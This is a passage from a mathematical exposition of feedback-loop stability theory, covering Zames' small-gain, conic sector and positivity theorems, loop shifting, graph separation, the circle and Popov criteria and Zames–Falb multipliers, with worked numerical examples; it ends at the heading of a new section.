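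The truncation in the proof also matters. Suppose $H_1$ passes its input unchanged and $H_2$ outputs −0.5 times the *next* value of its input. On whole signals, the gains are 1 and 0.5. With no external input, the loop equation is $e_t = 0.5e_{t+1}$, which the unbounded sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, … satisfies. On truncated signals, the gain of $H_2$ is infinite, so the theorem does not apply.

### The conic sector theorem

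The small-gain condition excludes most amplifiers with strong negative feedback. If an amplifier multiplies by 100 and its output is subtracted from its input, then $y_1 = 100u_1/101$ and the loop is stable. But the product of the gains is 100, so the condition fails, because it must also guarantee stability when the feedback has the opposite sign.

Zames' conic theorem uses the sign. Let $a < b$ with $b > 0$, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be two margins, one of them positive and the other zero. Suppose $H_2$ is interior conic with slopes $a + \varepsilon_2$ and $b - \varepsilon_2$. Then the loop is bounded if $H_1$ meets the condition for the sign of $a$:

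| Lower slope | Condition on $H_1$ |
|---|---|
| $a > 0$ | Exterior conic with slopes $-1/a - \varepsilon_1$ and $-1/b + \varepsilon_1$ |
| $a < 0$ | Interior conic with slopes $-1/b + \varepsilon_1$ and $-1/a - \varepsilon_1$ |
| $a = 0$ | $H_1 + (1/b - \varepsilon_1)I$ is positive, and $H_1$ has finite gain if $\varepsilon_2 = 0$ |

Here $I$ is the system that passes its input through unchanged. The incremental conditions give continuity in the same way.

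Small gain is the case $a = -\gamma_2$, $b = \gamma_2$, where $H_1$ must lie strictly between the slopes $-1/\gamma_2$ and $1/\gamma_2$. For the amplifier, suppose the feedback element is known to within 10 per cent, so that it lies between the slopes 0.9 and 1.1. Then $H_1$ must lie outside a narrow cone with slopes of about −1.11 and −0.91, and multiplication by 100 is far outside it.

### Loop shifting

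The three cases look unrelated, but a single rearrangement of the loop proves all of them. Let $c = (a+b)/2$ and $r = (b-a)/2$ be the centre and radius of the cone with slopes $a$ and $b$. Loop shifting subtracts the known part $c$ from $H_2$ and adds it to the other side of the loop. Write $y_2' = y_2 - ce_2$ for what remains of the output of $H_2$. Substituting $y_2 = ce_2 + y_2'$ and $e_2 = u_2 + y_1$ into the first loop equation gives

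$$e_1 + cy_1 = (u_1 - cu_2) - y_2'.$$

Now let $H_1'$ be the element that maps $e_1' = e_1 + cy_1$ to $y_1$. This is $H_1$ with the feedback $c$ connected around it. The rearranged loop has the same form as the original, with $u_1 - cu_2$ as its external input, and its signals are either the original ones or known combinations of them. However, $H_2 - cI$, whose gain is at most $r$, now takes the place of $H_2$. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is bounded if the gain of $H_1'$ is less than $1/r$.

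To see what this requires of $H_1$, square the inequality $\|e_1 + cy_1\|_T \ge r\|y_1\|_T$ and use $c^2 - r^2 = ab$:

$$\|e_1\|_T^2 + (a+b)\langle e_1, y_1\rangle_T + ab\|y_1\|_T^2 \ge 0.$$

If $a$ is positive, dividing by $ab$ gives the exterior cone with slopes $-1/a$ and $-1/b$. If $a$ is negative, the division reverses the inequality and gives the interior cone with the same slopes. If $a$ is zero, the last term vanishes, and dividing by $b$ gives the condition that $H_1 + (1/b)I$ is positive.

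This inequality bounds the gain of $H_1'$ by $1/r$, so the product of the gains is at most 1, but small gain needs a product strictly below 1. A margin on $H_2$ gives the strict inequality, because it reduces the radius to $r - \varepsilon_2$ without moving the centre, and the product is then at most $(r - \varepsilon_2)/r$.

A margin on $H_1$ takes one more step. Repeating the calculation with $\varepsilon_1$ in place gives

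$$\|e_1'\|_T^2 \ge r^2\|y_1\|_T^2 + \kappa\|e_1\|_T^2, \qquad \kappa = \varepsilon_1(b - a + ab\varepsilon_1) > 0.$$

For $\|y_1\|_T/\|e_1'\|_T$ to come arbitrarily close to $1/r$, $e_1$ would have to become negligible next to $e_1'$. Then $e_1'$ is nearly $cy_1$, so the ratio is close to $1/|c|$. These two values agree only if $|c| = r$, which with $b > 0$ means $a = 0$. The case $a = 0$ therefore needs the extra assumption of finite gain, under which a negligible $e_1$ would make $y_1$ negligible too.

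The amplifier shows how much the shift gains. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, $H_1'$ multiplies by $100/101$ and the product falls from 110 to 0.099. The incremental bound on the output is

$$\|\Delta y_1\| \le \frac{100/101}{1 - 10/101}\,\|\Delta u_1\| = \frac{100}{91}\,\|\Delta u_1\| \approx 1.10\,\|\Delta u_1\|,$$

if the cone on $H_2$ holds for changes. A feedback element that multiplies by exactly 0.9 attains this bound.

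Loop shifting also handles an element that is unstable by itself. For example, if $H_1$ is the system $y_t = 2y_{t-1} + e_{t-1}$ and $c = 2$, then $e_1' = e_1 + 2y_1$ and the shifted element is $y_t = e_{t-1}'$, a pure delay with gain 1. So the loop is bounded for every $H_2$ with centre 2 and radius less than 1. This limit on the radius can't be relaxed, because a radius of 1 would allow $H_2$ to have slope 1. The loop would then compute the running total of its input, which never dies away after a pulse.

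One can also shift by an edge of the cone. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) subtracts the upper slope $k_2$ from a nonlinearity in the sector from $k_1$ to $k_2$, which leaves the sector from $-(k_2 - k_1)$ to 0. To compensate, it replaces the matrix $A$ in the linear part, $\dot{x} = Ax - By_2$ with output $Cx$, by $A - k_2BC$. This leaves a single unknown slope, which the paper uses to look for the smallest lower slope that keeps the loop stable.

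An element usually fits many cones, and the choice of cone can change which elements are allowed in the rest of the loop. *Fixed-Order H2-Conic Control* (2021) recommends choosing the cone that leaves the most freedom for the controller while still covering the uncertainty in the controlled system. Suppose $H_2$ rotates vectors in the plane by 90 degrees. Its cone with centre $c$ has radius $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, so the slopes are −1 and 1 at $c = 0$, and about −0.41 and 2.41 at $c = 1$. The first cone requires $H_1$ to have gain below 1. The second requires $H_1$ to lie strictly between the slopes −0.41 and 2.41, which allows multiplication by 2 but rules out multiplication by −0.9. As $c$ grows, the lower slope approaches zero and the upper slope grows without limit, so the condition on $H_1$ approaches positivity.

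### The positivity theorem

A system is positive if $\langle u, y\rangle_T \ge 0$ for every input and every $T$. It is strongly positive if $\langle u, y\rangle_T \ge \sigma\|u\|_T^2$ for some $\sigma > 0$. By Zames' third theorem, the loop is bounded if both elements are positive and one of them is also strongly positive with finite gain.

The proof starts from an identity. Substituting the loop equations for $e_1$ and $e_2$ makes the terms in $\langle y_1, y_2\rangle_T$ cancel:

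$$\langle e_1, y_1\rangle_T + \langle e_2, y_2\rangle_T = \langle u_1, y_1\rangle_T + \langle u_2, y_2\rangle_T.$$

In a circuit this is an energy balance, with the energy that the two elements absorb on the left and the energy that the sources deliver on the right. Let $H_1$ be the strongly positive element, with gain $\gamma_1$, and let $u_2 = 0$. Since $\langle e_2, y_2\rangle_T$ is not negative,

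$$\sigma\|e_1\|_T^2 \le \langle e_1, y_1\rangle_T \le \langle u_1, y_1\rangle_T \le \gamma_1\|u_1\|_T\|e_1\|_T,$$

and therefore $\|e_1\|_T \le (\gamma_1/\sigma)\|u_1\|_T$. A nonzero $u_2$ adds a term of at most $\|u_2\|_T(\|u_1\|_T + \|e_1\|_T)$, because $y_2 = u_1 - e_1$. The left side grows with the square of $\|e_1\|_T$ and the right side only in proportion to it, so a bound still follows.

This theorem places no limit on the gain of $H_2$. If $H_2$ is an integrator and $H_1$ multiplies by a positive constant $k$, then $\gamma_1 = \sigma = k$ and $\|e_1\| \le \|u_1\|$, however large $k$ is. The small gain theorem doesn't apply here because an integrator has no finite gain.

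A feedback loop can be unstable if both of its elements are merely positive. For example, two integrators in a loop satisfy $\ddot{y}_2 + y_2 = u_1$, the equation of a frictionless spring, so a single push makes the loop oscillate forever.

A more flexible version lets one element make up for a shortage of passivity in the other. Write the condition on each element in the two-parameter form, $\langle e_i, y_i\rangle_T \ge \delta_i\|y_i\|_T^2 + \nu_i\|e_i\|_T^2$. The loop is bounded if

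$$\delta_1 + \nu_2 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_2 + \nu_1 > 0.$$

Each element's $\nu$ is paired with the other's $\delta$ because the output of each element is the input of the other. Cyrus and Lessard credit this result to Vidyasagar and recover it from their algebraic theorem. For instance, multiplication by −0.3 has $\nu_2 = -0.3$ and $\delta_2 = 0$, so it returns energy to the loop. Multiplication by $k$ can compensate if it has $\delta_1 > 0.3$ and $\nu_1 > 0$. Since $\nu_1 = k - \delta_1k^2$ for a constant, this is possible exactly when $k < 1/0.3$, or about 3.33. Solving the loop directly gives $y_1 = ku_1/(1 - 0.3k)$, whose denominator is zero at the same value.

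A suitable change of signals converts the positivity theorem into the small gain theorem and vice versa, because a system is positive exactly when the map from $u + y$ to $u - y$ has gain at most 1. This follows from the identity $\|u + y\|_T^2 - \|u - y\|_T^2 = 4\langle u, y\rangle_T$. Cyrus (2021) warns in *Stability of Interconnected Sector-Bounded Systems, with Application to Designing Optimization Algorithms* that the two tests can still give very different answers when applied to the same loop without the change of signals. They do so for the integrator loop.

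### Separated graphs

All three theorems have the same geometry, which is easiest to see with static scalar elements. Draw a plane with $e_1$ on the horizontal axis and $y_1$ on the vertical axis. The graph of $H_1$ is the set of points $(e_1, y_1)$. Draw $H_2$ in the same plane with its axes exchanged and the sign of its output reversed, as the points $(-y_2, e_2)$. This is its inverse graph. By the loop equations,

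$$(e_1, y_1) - (-y_2, e_2) = (u_1, -u_2).$$

The external inputs are therefore the difference between a point on one graph and a point on the other. If the graphs move apart in proportion to the distance from the origin, large signals in the loop require large external inputs, so the loop is bounded. If the graphs meet away from the origin, the loop can sustain a nonzero signal with no external input.

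With the constants 0.9 and −1, the graphs are the lines $y_1 = 0.9e_1$ and $y_1 = e_1$, which are about three degrees apart, so an input can produce signals much larger than itself. With the constants 1 and −1, the two lines coincide.

The reciprocals in the conic theorem come from this picture. If $H_2$ is in the sector with slopes $a$ and $b$, its inverse graph lies between the lines $y_1 = -e_1/a$ and $y_1 = -e_1/b$, and the graph of $H_1$ must lie outside that region. For positive elements, the graph of $H_1$ lies in the first and third quadrants and the inverse graph of $H_2$ lies in the second and fourth. Loop shifting shears the plane, sending $(e_1, y_1)$ to $(e_1 + cy_1, y_1)$, so that the region for $H_2$ becomes symmetric about the vertical axis.

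Teel and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem for systems with memory. A well-defined loop is stable if and only if the distance from each signal in the inverse graph to the other graph bounds the size of that signal. Engineers rarely know the exact graph of a dynamical system, so they enclose each graph in a simpler region. Zames' regions have straight edges, and Michael Safonov and Andrew Teel developed graph separation for more general regions, including ones with curved edges.

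Curved edges help when an element has no finite gain. In an example by Teel and colleagues, $H_1$ clips its input at −1 and 1, then passes it through a linear system whose output amplitude is at most $g$ times that of the clipped signal. The other element turns an input of amplitude $s$ into an output of amplitude up to $\varepsilon(e^s - 1)$. This exponential has no finite gain, so the classical small-gain theorem does not apply. But the output of $H_1$ can never exceed $g$, so if $\varepsilon(e^g - 1) < 1$, the signal that returns to $H_1$ without external input stays below the clipping level. The graphs separate under exactly this condition, which for $g = 2$ allows any positive $\varepsilon$ below about 0.157.

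In *The Extended Conic Sector Theorem* (2016), Leila Bridgeman and James Forbes extended the conic theorem to more combinations with elements that are unstable on their own, and to cones whose upper slope is negative. They also covered degenerate cones and systems that do not start from rest. Zames' case $a > 0$ already covers some unstable elements, such as the doubling system, but only with an interior conic $H_2$. The extended theorem allows $H_2$ to be exterior conic instead.

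With slopes −1 and 1 this extension gives a "large-gain" counterpart to small gain. Suppose that $\|y_1\|_T \ge \|e_1\|_T$ and $\|y_2\|_T \ge (1 + \varepsilon)\|e_2\|_T$ for every $T$. Going around the loop in the opposite direction,

$$(1 + \varepsilon)\|e_2\|_T \le \|y_2\|_T \le \|u_1\|_T + \|e_1\|_T \le \|u_1\|_T + \|u_2\|_T + \|e_2\|_T,$$

so $\varepsilon\|e_2\|_T \le \|u_1\|_T + \|u_2\|_T$. This looks as if it would prove the delayed doubling loop stable, which is false. It doesn't, because a delay fails the assumption: at the moment when a pulse arrives, the output is still zero. Large gain helps only if an element responds without delay.

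### When the conditions are necessary

These tests are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails one may still be stable. Whether the failure matters depends on how much we know about $H_2$. If we know only that $H_2$ lies in a certain cone, we want to know whether a single gain bound holds for the loop with every element of that cone.

Cyrus and Lessard answer this with a theorem about quadratic inequalities. It uses positive feedback, $e_1 = u_1 + y_2$, so a minus sign moves into one of the elements. A symmetric two-by-two matrix $M$ describes the cone of $H_2$ through

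$$M_{11}\|e_2\|^2 + 2M_{12}\langle e_2, y_2\rangle + M_{22}\|y_2\|^2 \ge 0,$$

and a matrix $N$ describes $H_1$ in the same way, with its output $y_1$ in the first position and its input $e_1$ in the second. If $M + N$ is negative definite, meaning that both its eigenvalues are negative, adding the two inequalities bounds the outputs by the inputs. For small gain, one can choose

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma_2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1/\gamma_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} -1/\gamma_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

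The sum has the diagonal entries $\gamma_2 - 1/\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_1 - 1/\gamma_2$, and both are negative exactly when $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$.

The explicit bound from their proof is slightly loose. With $\gamma_1 = 0.9$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, it limits the combined norm of the two outputs to 20.5 times that of the two inputs. The line-by-line argument gives a factor of 18.5, which is the best possible because two constant multipliers attain it.

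An earlier version of the theorem, by Cyrus and Lessard (2018), in *Unified Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Robust Stability*, comes with a table that translates Zames' conic theorem into this form. The table lists $M + N$ as negative definite in all three cases whenever one margin is positive. Calculation confirms this except for $a = 0$ with the margin on $H_1$ alone, where the sum is

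$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\varepsilon_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and has a zero eigenvalue. The exception matters. An integrator satisfies the positivity condition on $H_1$ for small $\varepsilon_1$, and the zero system satisfies the condition on $H_2$, but together they leave an integrator with no feedback. The requirement of finite gain excludes this pair.

Their later theorem also holds with something slightly weaker than an inner product. Cyrus explains in his thesis that the weaker notion is useful because two signals that agree up to time $T$ but differ afterwards have zero distance in the truncated norm. The algebra does not involve time, so the theorem separates two steps that older proofs combined.

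The graph-separation step concerns only $H_1$ and the cone. It replaces the equation $y_2 = H_2(e_2)$ with the weaker condition that the single pair $(e_2, y_2)$ satisfies the inequality with $M$. Cyrus and Lessard prove that the outputs remain bounded under this condition if and only if a suitable $N$ exists. The 2018 proof assumed that $H_1$ was linear. The later proof allows any $H_1$ and, when no suitable $N$ exists, directly constructs signals whose outputs are arbitrarily large relative to the inputs.

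The other step, interpolation, takes an offending pair $(e_2, y_2)$ and finds an admissible element that produces $y_2$ from $e_2$ and stays in the cone for every other input. If every linear relation is admissible, such an element exists, and Cyrus and Lessard show how to build one. The test is then exact, meaning that $H_1$ passes it if and only if a single gain bound holds for every partner in the cone. If $H_1$ fails, then for any proposed bound there is a partner that exceeds it, though different bounds may need different partners.

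If the class is smaller, it may not contain the system that makes the loop unstable. Let $H_1$ rotate vectors in the plane by 90 degrees, and suppose $H_2$ has gain at most 1. The small gain condition fails, and the loop can be unstable because $H_2$ could be the same rotation. The two rotations together reverse every vector, and the subtraction in the loop reverses it again, so the loop equation becomes $e_1 = u_1 + e_1$, which has no solution for a nonzero input. But if $H_2$ can only multiply by a constant $k$, it cannot be this rotation. Then $\|u_1\| = \sqrt{1 + k^2}\,\|e_1\|$, and the loop is bounded for every $k$, however large.

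The same thing happens with signals in time, where a delay replaces the rotation. If $H_1$ is linear and time-invariant, a worst partner can be a constant multiplier followed by a delay, as Cyrus and Lessard note from earlier results. A static nonlinearity, such as an activation function applied at each instant, cannot produce a delay, so for such elements the conic test is sufficient but in general not necessary. The same is true of the circle criterion, which expresses the test in terms of frequency. The linear partner that Cyrus and Lessard construct need not be causal, so their exactness result does not automatically carry over to systems that run forward in time.

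### Solutions, causality and internal states

Of these proofs, only the incremental small-gain argument shows that the loop equations have a solution. One can assume that the loop is well posed, meaning that each pair of inputs produces exactly one set of signals and the closed loop is causal. Zames instead worked with relations, so his theorems apply to whatever solutions exist. They therefore hold trivially when there are none, as for the gate with the pulse of height 1.2.

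Causality matters mainly when one measures a cone. Experiments and frequency-response calculations usually give inequalities for whole signals, but the proofs need them for signals truncated at every time $T$. The two forms are equivalent for a gain bound on a causal map, but an exterior cone condition can hold for whole signals and fail for truncated ones, as it does for the delay in the doubling loop.

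A bound on inputs and outputs also doesn't limit every variable inside an element. If $H_1$ contains a variable that doubles at every step but never affects the output, the loop can pass all the tests while this variable grows without limit. In continuous time, even a signal that the bound covers may not settle to zero. For example, pulses of height 1 at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, with widths $1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \dots$, have finite total energy but never die away.

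For discrete time, the 2018 paper by Cyrus and Lessard obtains convergence by changing the norm. Choose a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and give step $t$ the weight $\rho^{-2t}$ in the sum of squares, so that a signal has a finite norm only if it decays fast enough. The algebra is unchanged. If the weighted test succeeds and $H_1$ is linear and time-invariant with no hidden or unreachable internal variables, its state $x_t$ satisfies

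$$\|x_t\| \le C\rho^t\|x_0\|$$

for some constant $C$ when the external inputs are zero.

In the weighted norm, a one-step delay has gain $1/\rho$, because it moves each value to a step with a larger weight. For the doubling system with a static $H_2$ of centre 2 and radius 0.5, loop shifting leaves a delay in feedback with an element of gain 0.5. The product of the weighted gains is $0.5/\rho$, so the test succeeds for every $\rho$ above 0.5. Without external inputs the loop obeys $|y_t| \le 0.5|y_{t-1}|$, so the test comes arbitrarily close to the true worst-case decay rate of 0.5.

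## The circle criterion: testing a loop with one linear element

Applying the conic theorem requires showing that an element lies inside or outside a cone for every possible input. If the element is linear and time-invariant, a single plot is enough. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (Zames, 1966), the cones become circles in the complex plane, and engineers call the resulting test the circle criterion.

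### Frequency response and the Nyquist plot

If a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ enters a stable linear, time-invariant system, the output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency with a new amplitude and phase. These changes define a complex number $G(j\omega)$, whose modulus is the factor by which the amplitude changes and whose angle is the phase shift. The Nyquist plot is the curve that $G(j\omega)$ traces as $\omega$ runs over all real numbers.

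Take as $H_1$ the system that obeys $\ddot y_1 + 2\dot y_1 + y_1 = k e_1$ with $k > 0$. Its transfer function, the formula that gives $G(j\omega)$ when $s = j\omega$, is

$$G(s) = \frac{k}{(s+1)^2}.$$

The other element is a scalar function, $y_2 = \varphi(e_2)$, in the sector from 0 to 1. $G$ multiplies a constant input by $k$. It multiplies the amplitude of a sinusoid by $k/2$ at $\omega = 1$, where the output lags by 90 degrees, and by $k/4$ at $\omega = \sqrt3$, where the lag is 120 degrees. As the frequency rises, the lag approaches 180 degrees and the output amplitude approaches zero.

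The gain of $G$ is $k$, the largest modulus on the plot, and the gain of $\varphi$ is at most 1. The small-gain theorem therefore proves the loop stable for $k < 1$.

### From cones to discs

Parseval's theorem gives the norm of a signal in terms of its frequency components. The linear element multiplies each component by $G(j\omega)$, so a stable $G$ is interior conic with centre $c$ and radius $r$ exactly when $|G(j\omega) - c| \le r$ at every frequency. The cone thus corresponds to a disc in the complex plane whose diameter runs along the real axis from $c - r$ to $c + r$, the slopes of the cone's two edges.

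If $\varphi$ lies in the sector from $a$ to $b$, the conic theorem restricts where $H_1$ can lie relative to the cone with slopes $-1/a$ and $-1/b$. For negative $a$, the Nyquist plot must stay inside the disc whose diameter joins $-1/a$ and $-1/b$ on the real axis. For $a = 0$, the disc becomes a half-plane, and the condition is $\mathrm{Re}\,G(j\omega) > -1/b$. For positive $a$, the plot must stay outside the disc.

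In the example,

$$\mathrm{Re}\,G(j\omega) = \frac{k(1 - \omega^2)}{(1 + \omega^2)^2},$$

which is smallest at $\omega^2 = 3$, where it equals $-k/8$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the circle criterion therefore allows every $k$ below 8. Other sectors give other limits:

| Sector of $\varphi$ | Where the plot of $G$ must stay | Criterion holds for $k$ below |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | Inside the disc from −1 to 1 | 1 |
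| −0.5 to 1 | Inside the disc from −1 to 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | To the right of −1 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Outside the disc from −2 to −1 | 48 |

The sector from −1 to 1 gives the small-gain condition. All four sectors have the same upper slope, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing more about the lower slope.

When $a$ is positive, staying outside the disc is not enough, because it gives an exterior cone on whole signals and the conic theorem needs one on truncated signals. *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems* (Krebbekx, Tóth and Das, 2025) states that the plot must also encircle the disc counterclockwise once for every unstable pole of $G$. A pole is a value of $s$ at which $G(s)$ is infinite, and each unstable pole corresponds to a growing exponential in the element's own motion. The delayed doubling loop fails this second requirement. Its plot is a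 circle of radius 2 that keeps its distance from −1 but winds around it clockwise, and since a delay has no unstable pole, the plot should not wind around −1 at all.

Krebbekx and colleagues show that the gain from $u_1$ to $y_1$ is at most $1/d$, where $d$ is the smallest distance from the curve $1/G(j\omega)$ to the disc whose diameter runs from $-b$ to $-a$. In the example with the sector from 0 to 1, $d = \sqrt{2/k} - 1/2$ for $k$ between 2 and 8. The gain bound rises from 2 at $k = 2$ to about 4.8 at $k = 4$ and about 29 at $k = 7$.

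Jayawardhana, Logemann and Ryan (2011), in *The Circle Criterion and Input-to-State Stability*, show that conditions like those of the circle criterion also bound the internal state by the sum of two terms. One depends on the initial state and decays over time, and the other depends on the size of the disturbance. If the nonlinearity leaves its sector only on a bounded interval, a similar bound holds with an added constant. This case includes some circuits with a tunnel-diode element, whose resistance is negative near zero voltage.

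### What the limit of 8 assumes

The circle criterion uses no property of $\varphi$ except its cone. An element with memory can lie in the same cone and make the loop oscillate at $k = 8$. Let $H_2$ output the average of its present input and its input 1.21 seconds earlier. Half the output comes from the present input and half from the delayed input, so $H_2$ has centre 1/2 and radius 1/2. At $\omega = \sqrt3$, $H_2$ multiplies a sine wave by about $0.25 - 0.43j$, and $G$ multiplies it by about $-1 - 1.73j$. The product is −1, and the subtraction in the loop reverses the sign, so the wave returns to its starting point unchanged.

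If $\varphi$ multiplies by a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the loop satisfies $\ddot y_1 + 2\dot y_1 + (1 + k\kappa)y_1 = ku_1$ and is stable for every positive $k$. Aizerman conjectured that a loop that is stable for every constant slope in a sector is also stable for every nonlinearity in that sector. Jayawardhana and colleagues note that the conjecture is false but becomes true if the constants may be complex, and they relate the complex version to the circle criterion. These complex constants fill the disc whose diameter runs from $a$ to $b$, and $0.25 - 0.43j$ lies on its edge.

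### Popov's criterion

A valve whose characteristic stays the same all day gives an engineer more to work with than a cone. Popov's criterion uses two additional facts about $\varphi$, namely that it has no memory and that it does not change with time. Suppose $u_2 = 0$, so that $e_2 = y_1$, and let $\Phi(y) = \int_0^y \varphi(s)\,ds$, which is never negative for a sector with $a = 0$. If the system starts at rest, the chain rule gives

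$$\langle \dot y_1, y_2\rangle_T = \int_0^T \varphi(y_1)\,\dot y_1\,dt = \Phi(y_1(T)) \ge 0.$$

For the example, add this to the sector inequality $\langle y_1, y_2\rangle_T \ge \|y_2\|_T^2$. With $z = y_1 + \dot y_1$, the result is $\langle z, y_2\rangle_T \ge \|y_2\|_T^2$. The equation for $H_1$ now reads $\dot z + z = ke_1$, and multiplying it by $z$ and integrating gives $\langle z, e_1\rangle_T \ge \|z\|_T^2/k$. Since $u_1 = e_1 + y_2$,

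$$\langle z, u_1\rangle_T \ge \frac{\|z\|_T^2}{k} + \|y_2\|_T^2.$$

So $\|z\|_T \le k\|u_1\|_T$. The system $\dot y_1 + y_1 = z$, which takes $z$ to $y_1$, has gain 1. Hence $\|y_1\|_T \le k\|u_1\|_T$ for every positive $k$. This bound is the best possible, because when $\varphi = 0$ the loop reduces to $G$, which has gain $k$.

In general, Popov's criterion asks for a number $q \ge 0$ such that

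$$\mathrm{Re}\,[(1 + j\omega q)\,G(j\omega)] > -\frac{1}{b}$$

at every frequency, with some margin, for a stable $G$ whose response vanishes at high frequency. With $q = 1$ the left side is $k/(1 + \omega^2)$ in the example, which is positive for every $k > 0$.

The assumption of time invariance is essential. Suppose the slope of the feedback element is 0 whenever $y_1$ moves away from zero and 1 whenever it moves back. The loop would be stable if either slope were held constant. At $k = 20$, the motion away from zero lasts 1 second and the return lasts 0.40 seconds, so the slope switches on a fixed schedule and the element is a time-varying multiplier. Solving the equation on each stretch shows that $y_1$ crosses zero 13 per cent faster after each swing, so the oscillation grows without any input. The same schedule, with the return time adjusted to $k$, makes the loop unstable for every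 $k$ above about 16.8.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

The factor $1 + qs$ in Popov's criterion is a multiplier, which changes the phase of $G$ while preserving the inequality that the nonlinearity satisfies. This one advances the phase by up to 90 degrees, which offsets part of the 180-degree lag. Permitting a larger class of multipliers allows more linear elements to pass the test.

A much larger class of multipliers can be used if $\varphi$ is also monotone, meaning its output never falls when its input rises. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) credits O'Shea with the idea and Zames and Falb with its formal theory. It describes the class as the most general set of time-invariant multipliers then known for static, time-invariant, monotone elements.

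A Zames–Falb multiplier has the form $M = 1 - H$. The operator $H$ adds up earlier and later copies of its input with nonnegative weights whose total is less than 1. If $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and $b$, the loop is stable when

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[M(j\omega)\left(\frac{1}{b} + G(j\omega)\right)\right] > 0$$

at every frequency, again with some margin. If $\varphi$ is odd, so that $\varphi(-x) = -\varphi(x)$, the weights may also be negative, provided their absolute values add up to less than 1.

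The proof depends on comparing the nonlinearity's output with shifted copies of its input. Because $\varphi$ is monotone, its integral $\Phi$ is convex, and hence $\Phi(p) - \Phi(q) \le (p - q)\varphi(p)$ for any two numbers. Put $p = u(t)$ and $q = u(t - \tau)$ and integrate over all time. The left side vanishes, because shifting a signal does not change the integral of $\Phi(u)$, so

$$\int u(t - \tau)\,y(t)\,dt \le \int u(t)\,y(t)\,dt.$$

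The output's inner product with the input is therefore at least as large as its inner product with any shifted copy of the input. The weights in $H$ add up to less than 1, so subtracting the weighted shifted copies leaves $\langle Mu, y\rangle \ge 0$.

Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, give a discrete-time example in which the linear element obeys

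$$y_t = 0.5y_{t-1} + g\,(2e_{t-1} + 0.92e_{t-2})$$

and the nonlinearity has slopes between 0 and 1. Calculation shows that the circle criterion holds for $g$ up to about 0.65. At $g = 0.9$ the multiplier that subtracts 0.99 times the previous value still proves a finite gain, with a bound of about 121. For odd nonlinearities a different multiplier lowers the bound to 12.4.

### Which tests survive for changes in the input

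These gain bounds all compare an output with zero, but the argument for the circle criterion also works for the difference between two outputs. If the slope of $\varphi$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, then $\Delta y$ lies between $a\Delta u$ and $b\Delta u$ at each instant, and $G$, being linear, acts on differences as it does on signals. The incremental gain of the example is therefore also at most about 4.8 for $k = 4$ and slopes between 0 and 1.

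Popov's criterion does not carry over. Let $\varphi$ be ReLU and $k = 20$, and choose a smooth motion $y^*$ that repeatedly stays below zero for 1 second and above it for 0.40 seconds. Some input produces this motion, since one can solve the loop equation for $u_1$. Now disturb the input briefly. As long as the resulting difference $w$ is small beside $y^*$, it obeys

$$\ddot w + 2\dot w + (1 + 20\,\varphi'(y^*))\,w = 0$$

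except near the instants when $y^*$ crosses zero. The slope $\varphi'(y^*)$ switches between 0 and 1 on the schedule that made the time-varying loop unstable. With the right timing, the difference grows by 13 per cent every 1.40 seconds, or about a thousandfold in 80 seconds. Making $y^*$ larger and its crossings faster lets this growth continue as long as one likes. Popov's argument limits the gain of this loop to 20, but its incremental gain is infinite.

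Zames–Falb multipliers fail for the same reason. Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that these multipliers do not in general preserve positivity for differences, a result that Heath and colleagues recount. The difference between two outputs of a static function is

$$\Delta y(t) = \varphi(u^*(t) + \Delta u(t)) - \varphi(u^*(t)),$$

and this is a different function of $\Delta u$ at each moment, because $u^*(t)$ moves. The proof for a single signal shifted $\Phi(u)$ in time without changing its integral, which is no longer legitimate when the function itself varies.

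A calculation with ReLU confirms the failure. Let one input alternate between 1 and −3, and another between 2 and −1. The outputs then alternate between 1 and 0, and between 2 and 0. Over one period, the inputs differ by 1 and then 2, while the outputs differ by 1 and then 0. The inner product of these two difference sequences is 1, but shifting the input differences by one step raises it to 2. A multiplier that subtracts 0.9 times the previous value therefore gives $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, although each input separately satisfies the Zames–Falb inequality. A similar misuse of multipliers later led to an error in published bounds for neural networks.

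The failure is less severe when the undisturbed signal has a simple form. If the input to $\varphi$ is constant, the function relating the differences does not vary with time, so every Zames–Falb multiplier of the nonnegative kind still works. Heath and colleagues use this to show that noise of small average power, added to a constant external signal, causes only a small deviation from a unique steady output. If the input is periodic, that function is periodic too, and multipliers can safely use only shifts by whole periods. Altshuller introduced multipliers restricted to such shifts, which can be used to prove that the loop has a single periodic response and approaches it from every starting state. However, these multipliers can do no better than the circle criterion if the guarantee must hold for every period.

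Fromion and Safonov devised an example in which the loss of continuity is easy to observe. The linear element is

$$G(s) = \frac{909}{(s^2 + 0.1s + 1)(s + 100)},$$

and a Zames–Falb multiplier very close to Popov's $1 + 9s$ proves that the loop has finite gain. Heath and colleagues simulated it with a saturation that clips at −1 and 1 and with $u_2 = \sin 2t$. Depending on its starting state, the loop settles into one of two responses. In one of them the signal entering the saturation has amplitude 0.49, so it never reaches the clipping level. In the other it does. The circle criterion excludes this behaviour only if one lowers the constant 909 to less than 20.77.

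Their discrete-time loop is even less regular. In a simulation of a million steps with $g = 0.9$, a dead-zone nonlinearity and an input that repeats every five steps, the output did not settle into a cycle. The distance between nearby states grew by about 1.2 per cent per step on average, a sign of chaos, even though the loop has finite gain. With $g = 0.7$, the output settled into a five-step cycle, as an Altshuller multiplier guarantees.

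### Several uncertain elements

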